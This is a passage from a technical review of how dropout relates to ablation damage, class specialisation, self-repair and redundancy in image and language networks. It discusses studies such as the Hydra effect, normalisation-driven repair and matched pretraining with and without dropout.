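These networks kept benefiting from data at drop rates far above those in training, so the training fraction isn't a hard limit. Morcos and colleagues' results for true labels also suggest this. But in Pan and colleagues' networks, a higher drop rate in training clearly extended the range. This may be because their layers were much narrower and had fewer spare units, or because they measured something different. The loss can stop improving with data well before or after accuracy starts to fall.

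The networks failed to learn at all when trained with a drop rate above about 0.7. Pan and colleagues compare the breakdown at high drop rates in testing to a particular kind of phase transition in physics. This comparison is less convincing, because a rival formula fits the measurements almost as well and neither formula fits them to within their estimated errors.

### Damage to particular classes

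Measuring only overall accuracy after ablation can miss specialisation. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's preference for one class hardly predicted how much removing the unit harmed the network's performance, with a correlation of 0.095 in their MNIST networks. They suggested that highly selective units may be unnecessary or even harmful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a single unit does reduce accuracy, but the loss is concentrated in a few classes. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit (here, a channel) that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than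 half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large accuracy drops by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random mixtures of units instead of single ones. The worst drops were smaller for the mixtures, so single units were more specialised than arbitrary directions in the layer. The classes most affected by removing a unit also usually matched what that unit responded to.

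They then removed groups of units, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. The network therefore depended heavily on a few particular units for each class.

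To see what dropout changes, Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the network that dropped half the channels in the last convolutional layer. Both versions had ordinary dropout in later layers. Throughout the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less than in the original network. Fewer units responded to a recognisable concept, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. In the layer before, where no channels were dropped, removing single units damaged particular classes more than in the original network.

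Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout scatters class-specific information across the layer. The smaller drops in accuracy could also result from duplication, because a network with several copies of a bed detector could lose one and still recognise bedrooms. The fall in the number of recognisable units favours scattering, since copies of a bed detector should still respond to beds. Scattering also matches the linear example, in which dropout favoured two units that each carried a mixture of signals.

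This seems to contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found that dropout made a network's weights more specific to classes. But their masks could remove any number of weights, while this test removed one unit, and a class could depend on a particular group of units without depending on any one of them. The networks also differed in size and data. Zhou and colleagues report group removals only for the network without channel dropout, so their results don't show whether channel dropout also made chosen groups less important.

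### Does dropout make zero a fair replacement?

Dropout randomly sets units' outputs to zero during training, so zero ablation should cause less spoofing in a network trained with dropout than in one trained without it. The damage measured should therefore be closer to the damage from losing the information alone.

Dropout sets units to zero during training, which makes zero ablation of a single dropout network easier to interpret but biases comparisons with ordinary networks. If zero ablation does less damage to the dropout network, that network may hold the information in more places, or its later layers may only have learned to work with zeros. Replacing each removed unit's output with the best constant in both networks, with the usual rescaling, would reduce the bias.

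Dropout often sets each unit to zero during training, but ablating many units together can still produce a combination that the network never encountered in training. With 60,000 images, Morcos and colleagues' 5,000 epochs of dropout training would involve 300 million masks. At a dropout probability of 0.3, a given group of 10 units would all be off in about 1,800 of these masks. A given group of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of all being off in even one mask.

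Ablating 20 units from a layer of 2,048 can remove every copy of one detector, which dropout almost never does during training. Losing a random 20 would hardly matter, since they are about 1% of the layer, far below the fraction that dropout removes in training. Ablating a whole attention head is an extreme case, because if dropout acts separately on each of the head's 64 outputs at p = 0.1, it switches off the entire head with probability 10⁻⁶⁴.

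Dropping larger pieces of a network during training often exposes it to some of the removals used in ablation. LayerDrop, for example, regularly removes whole layers, although Fan and colleagues' model still performed badly when a long run of consecutive layers was removed. For standard dropout, the most useful experiment would repeat Zhou and colleagues' group removals on matched networks trained with and without dropout, replacing each removed group's activations with the best constant.

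## Do language models need dropout to survive the loss of a part?

The idea that dropout gives language models backup components comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the circuit GPT-2 small uses for the Mary-and-John task. When the main attention heads in that circuit were removed, other heads, called backup heads, took over. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the GPT-2 study suggested dropout as the cause.

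It is a reasonable guess that dropout produces backup heads, since it rewards duplication. But ordinary dropout at this rate would almost never switch off a whole head, so it would have to produce them indirectly, by rewarding duplicates of individual outputs. A simpler test is to look for the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

### Self-repair without dropout

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a 32-layer, 7-billion-weight language model from the company's Chinchilla family. It was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer-dropping. Each layer has an attention part, made of heads, and an MLP part, made of ordinary units. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as a named player's sport, and studied the model's most probable answer.

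They measured the logit of that answer, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. Because of the residual connections, this score is a sum of contributions from the attention and MLP parts, if the final normalisation step is held fixed. A part's direct effect is its own contribution to the sum. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the part is ablated and the later parts adjust. The researchers used resample ablation, which replaces a part's output with outputs from other prompts, in this case 15 of them.

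For most prompts and layers, ablating a part did less damage than its direct effect implied. It should do at least as much, because ablation removes the part's own contribution and may also disrupt later parts that use its output. To find out why, the researchers compared each later part's contribution with and without the ablation. When they ablated the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The general term is self-repair, meaning that later parts of a network change their output to make up for an ablated part.

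In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated attention part explained 92% of the variation in how strongly later parts compensated.

Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues say they "disprove" the earlier hypothesis, which is right if the hypothesis is that dropout is necessary. Dropout could still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one removed heads while the other removed whole attention layers. Training an otherwise identical Chinchilla model with dropout would have shown whether dropout increases self-repair.

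#### Repair without a spare part

Late MLP parts often lower the score of the most likely answer. When an ablation removes the attention output that had raised that score, these MLP parts lower it by less, so some of this repair happens without any part substituting for the lost one. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation was of this kind.

Suppose an attention part adds 10 to the score and a later MLP part subtracts 70% of whatever it receives, leaving 3. Ablating the attention part leaves 0. The score falls by only 3, although the part's direct effect was 10, so the researchers' measure counts 70% of the damage as repaired. But the network had no other source for the answer, and none of the original signal remains.

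A high rate of self-repair is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. The extra contribution from layer 20 looks more like a real substitute, but it too may restore only the score. McGrath and colleagues note that further experiments, with several ablations at once, would be needed to tell whether later attention parts also replace the information the ablated part would have supplied to the rest of the network.

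They find the effect puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so the capacity for repair seems wasted. They suggest that training itself may sometimes break part of the network, creating a "natural dropout" that rewards robustness, but they stress that this is conjecture. They also mention an explanation others have suggested, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

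### Single heads and uneven repair

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed one attention head at a time and tested on general text. They used models of several families and sizes, including GPT-2 and Pythia, a set of open research models. They typically tested the Pythia models on a million tokens from the models' own training data.

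They define self-repair as the change in the correct next word's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of different models showed self-repair. They averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because a head matters on only a small share of tokens.

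The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, and it did better without the head. For some heads, how much they contributed had no clear relation to how much the score changed without them. If each head had a dedicated backup, the pattern would probably be more regular.

#### Normalisation as a source of repair

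Some of the repair comes from a step that contains no alternative information. Before the model calculates its scores, it divides the running total of all contributions by a number S, which is proportional to the total's size. A head with a large direct effect usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the total, so removing it makes the total smaller. The new divisor S′ is then smaller too, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the score as

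Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where logit is the original score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% difference in the divisor has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, or 38%, because it applies to the whole score and not just to the head's share.

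The researchers estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They show it most clearly in the last attention layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer of this model, so only the final normalisation comes after that attention layer. For one head, chosen because it showed the effect well, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore affects how much self-repair a study finds.

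Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small groups of MLP units that normally counteract earlier outputs and do so less after an ablation. The units involved varied by prompt. This is the same mechanism as the reduced subtraction in the Chinchilla model, at a finer scale.

Their more speculative explanation is iterative inference, the idea that each layer moves the model's prediction a little closer to the answer. If an earlier layer does less, a later one has more left to correct, so self-repair would arise as a side effect, even without dropout or other random damage during training. Greff and colleagues gave a similar account of residual networks for images.

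### Layers that partly reverse the one before

More recent measurements show that later layers counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what each layer adds to the running total with what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two contributions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

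If layers only built on each other's output, the similarity between their contributions should be around zero or above. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens, and some pairs reached −0.4. For two contributions of equal size, −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and did not appear between layers further apart.

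The typical similarity of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and the similarity between random directions in a space that large has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real layers use fewer directions than that, so Patrawala and colleagues also paired each layer's contribution on one token with the next layer's on a different token. This gave a standard deviation of 0.033, which still puts −0.2 about six standard deviations below zero.

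Models acquire the pattern during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21% and stronger by the end. The researchers also showed that each layer responds directly to the one before by scaling a layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size before the next layer received it. The opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output in some cases pointed in the missing contribution's direction and partly restored it. That resembles self-repair, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that such large changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

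The correction is also selective. The next layer cancelled a change in its input almost completely along some directions and reinforced it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

#### Is dropout the reason for the exceptions?

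GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In a single remark, Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible, noting that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout steps after its attention and MLP parts. They did not train matched models to test this, and they don't give the dropout rates that Microsoft used. A dropout step with a rate of zero does nothing, so having one in the design doesn't show that Microsoft trained Phi with dropout.

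Even if both families did, this would be a correlation across seven families, with an explanation chosen after the result was known. If two of the seven lacked the pattern for reasons unrelated to dropout, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that they were the two with dropout steps. GPT-2, which dates from 2019, also differs from the newer families in size, training data and several parts of its design.

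The theory makes the suggestion plausible. In the two-input example, dropout heavily penalised the weights (2, −1), where one contribution partly cancels the other. A layer that partly reverses the previous layer's effect is similar. But the penalty is proportional to p/q, which is only 1/9 at GPT-2's dropout rate of 0.1, and the example has no layers.

If dropout does suppress these corrections, it would remove one source of self-repair, because losing a layer does less damage when the next layer normally cancels part of its output. But dropout is also supposed to increase self-repair by creating backup heads. Both effects could occur, so total self-repair might rise or fall.

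### The same models with and without dropout

Few studies have trained the same language model with and without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) did so for pretraining on general text in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, which predict the next word. (The main text describes the BERT model as BERT-base, while an appendix says BERT-Large.) They mainly compared no dropout, a constant dropout rate of 0.1 for BERT or 0.3 for Pythia, and "early dropout", which stops after 35% of training.

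The models without dropout had the lowest loss on new text. They also did better on the other tests:

- The Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.
- BERT was better at answering questions about a passage, after further training on that task.
- BERT was slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, also after further training.

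Early dropout was worse than none as well. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

These results make sense if dropout mainly prevents overfitting. Hinton and colleagues' digit networks were trained on the same images many times, but language models usually go through their pretraining text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. Liu and colleagues note that developers have largely stopped using dropout in large language models for this reason, though without a thorough test. The early models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas the report on the first LLaMA models doesn't mention dropout.

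Dropout also slowed learning, so longer training might narrow the gap. The comparison is still a fair guide to practice, because developers have limited training budgets. The result is less certain for much larger models. Liu and colleagues expect it to hold, but the largest model they trained had 1.4 billion weights.

The scores show that using dropout in pretraining makes complete models perform worse, whether or not it makes them more robust. Because all the models were tested complete, the scores don't show which would best survive losing a part.

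#### Editing stored facts

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing redundancy by changing facts stored in the BERT models. An editor should be able to change a fact that a model stores in one place, but if the model stores several copies, changing one may leave the others intact, and the model might still give the old answer to a reworded question.

To create new "facts", the researchers shuffled the answers within each kind of relation, so that a person might be paired with someone else's birthplace. They trained the edits on some wordings of each fact and tested them on others. They used two methods:

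- MEND calculates how ordinary training on the new fact would change the weights, then uses a small learned network to turn this into an edit that leaves other facts alone.
- ReFT leaves the weights as they are and adjusts the model's internal signals at the first and last tokens.

After enough pretraining, MEND edits succeeded more often in the model pretrained without dropout. The difference was significant across five runs, but Liu and colleagues describe the models without dropout as only slightly more editable. With ReFT, there was no significant difference.

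They hypothesise that dropout made BERT store multiple independent copies of each fact. This fits the theory, but they didn't count or locate any copies. Dropout might instead have spread each fact over more weights without duplicating it, as Zhou and colleagues concluded for image classes. The dropout model was also worse at its basic task, which may have made it harder to edit regardless of how it stored facts.

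Liu and colleagues attribute the ReFT result to ReFT working in separate directions of the signal, which makes the distance between stored copies matter less. That is possible, but a hypothesis that fits both a difference and no difference needs a more direct test. Researchers could find the weights that matter most for a fact, ablate them, and check whether the model can still produce it. The fact would remain available if there were copies elsewhere, whereas a fact spread thinly over many weights should weaken gradually with damage.

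The researchers have released their pretrained models, so the matched comparison missing from the work on self-repair may not require new training. Ablating single heads in the Pythia models trained with and without dropout would show whether dropout adds backup heads. Comparing neighbouring layers would test the suggestion about corrections.

### Specialised neurons in larger models

None of these studies tested for specialisation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights. The study used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains follow the division of labour between networks in the human brain.

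Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers estimated the effect of patching each neuron (a hidden unit in an MLP part) by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer was to it. This avoids running the model separately for each neuron. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

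They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that either task uses. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. If each task uses the same number of neurons, two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their selected neurons, and two in different domains share about 6%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains, and worked much better than grouping them by similarity of wording.

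Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by changing the activity of neurons selected for one task while the model did a different task. They replaced that activity with the values the same neurons had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. (Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7.) The table shows the drops by domain.

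| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is direct evidence of specialisation, and it is strongest for language and formal reasoning. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The average drop of 25.9 points also overstates the effect, because formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Many of its tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average drop of about 19 points.

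Much of the damage is also what Li and Janson call spoofing, because activity from the alternative prompt points to the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the drops on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
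| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Tasks in other domains lost less than one point on average with either mean or zero ablation, so the neurons are still specialised by this measure. But the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons. A network can therefore have specialised neurons and tolerate losing them, perhaps because many less important neurons contribute to the same tasks.

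The separation is clearest among the few most important neurons. When the researchers replaced the activity of the top 5% of neurons in the same model with activity from the alternative prompt, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. Much of the network evidently serves several domains, so these groups are only partly modules, if a module is a group that depends little on the rest of the network.

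Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation keeps different computations from interfering with each other, both when the model uses them together and when training updates one of them. This explanation doesn't involve dropout, and they don't report whether the six models were trained with it. Given Liu and colleagues' account of current practice, the models probably weren't, but confirming this would require the training settings of each one.

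The study also included GPT-2 small, which did train with dropout. It showed much weaker specialisation, nearly all of it in language. We can't conclude that dropout caused this, because GPT-2 small has only 124 million weights and failed almost all of the reasoning tasks. A model that can't do arithmetic is unlikely to have neurons specialised for it, whether or not it trained with dropout.
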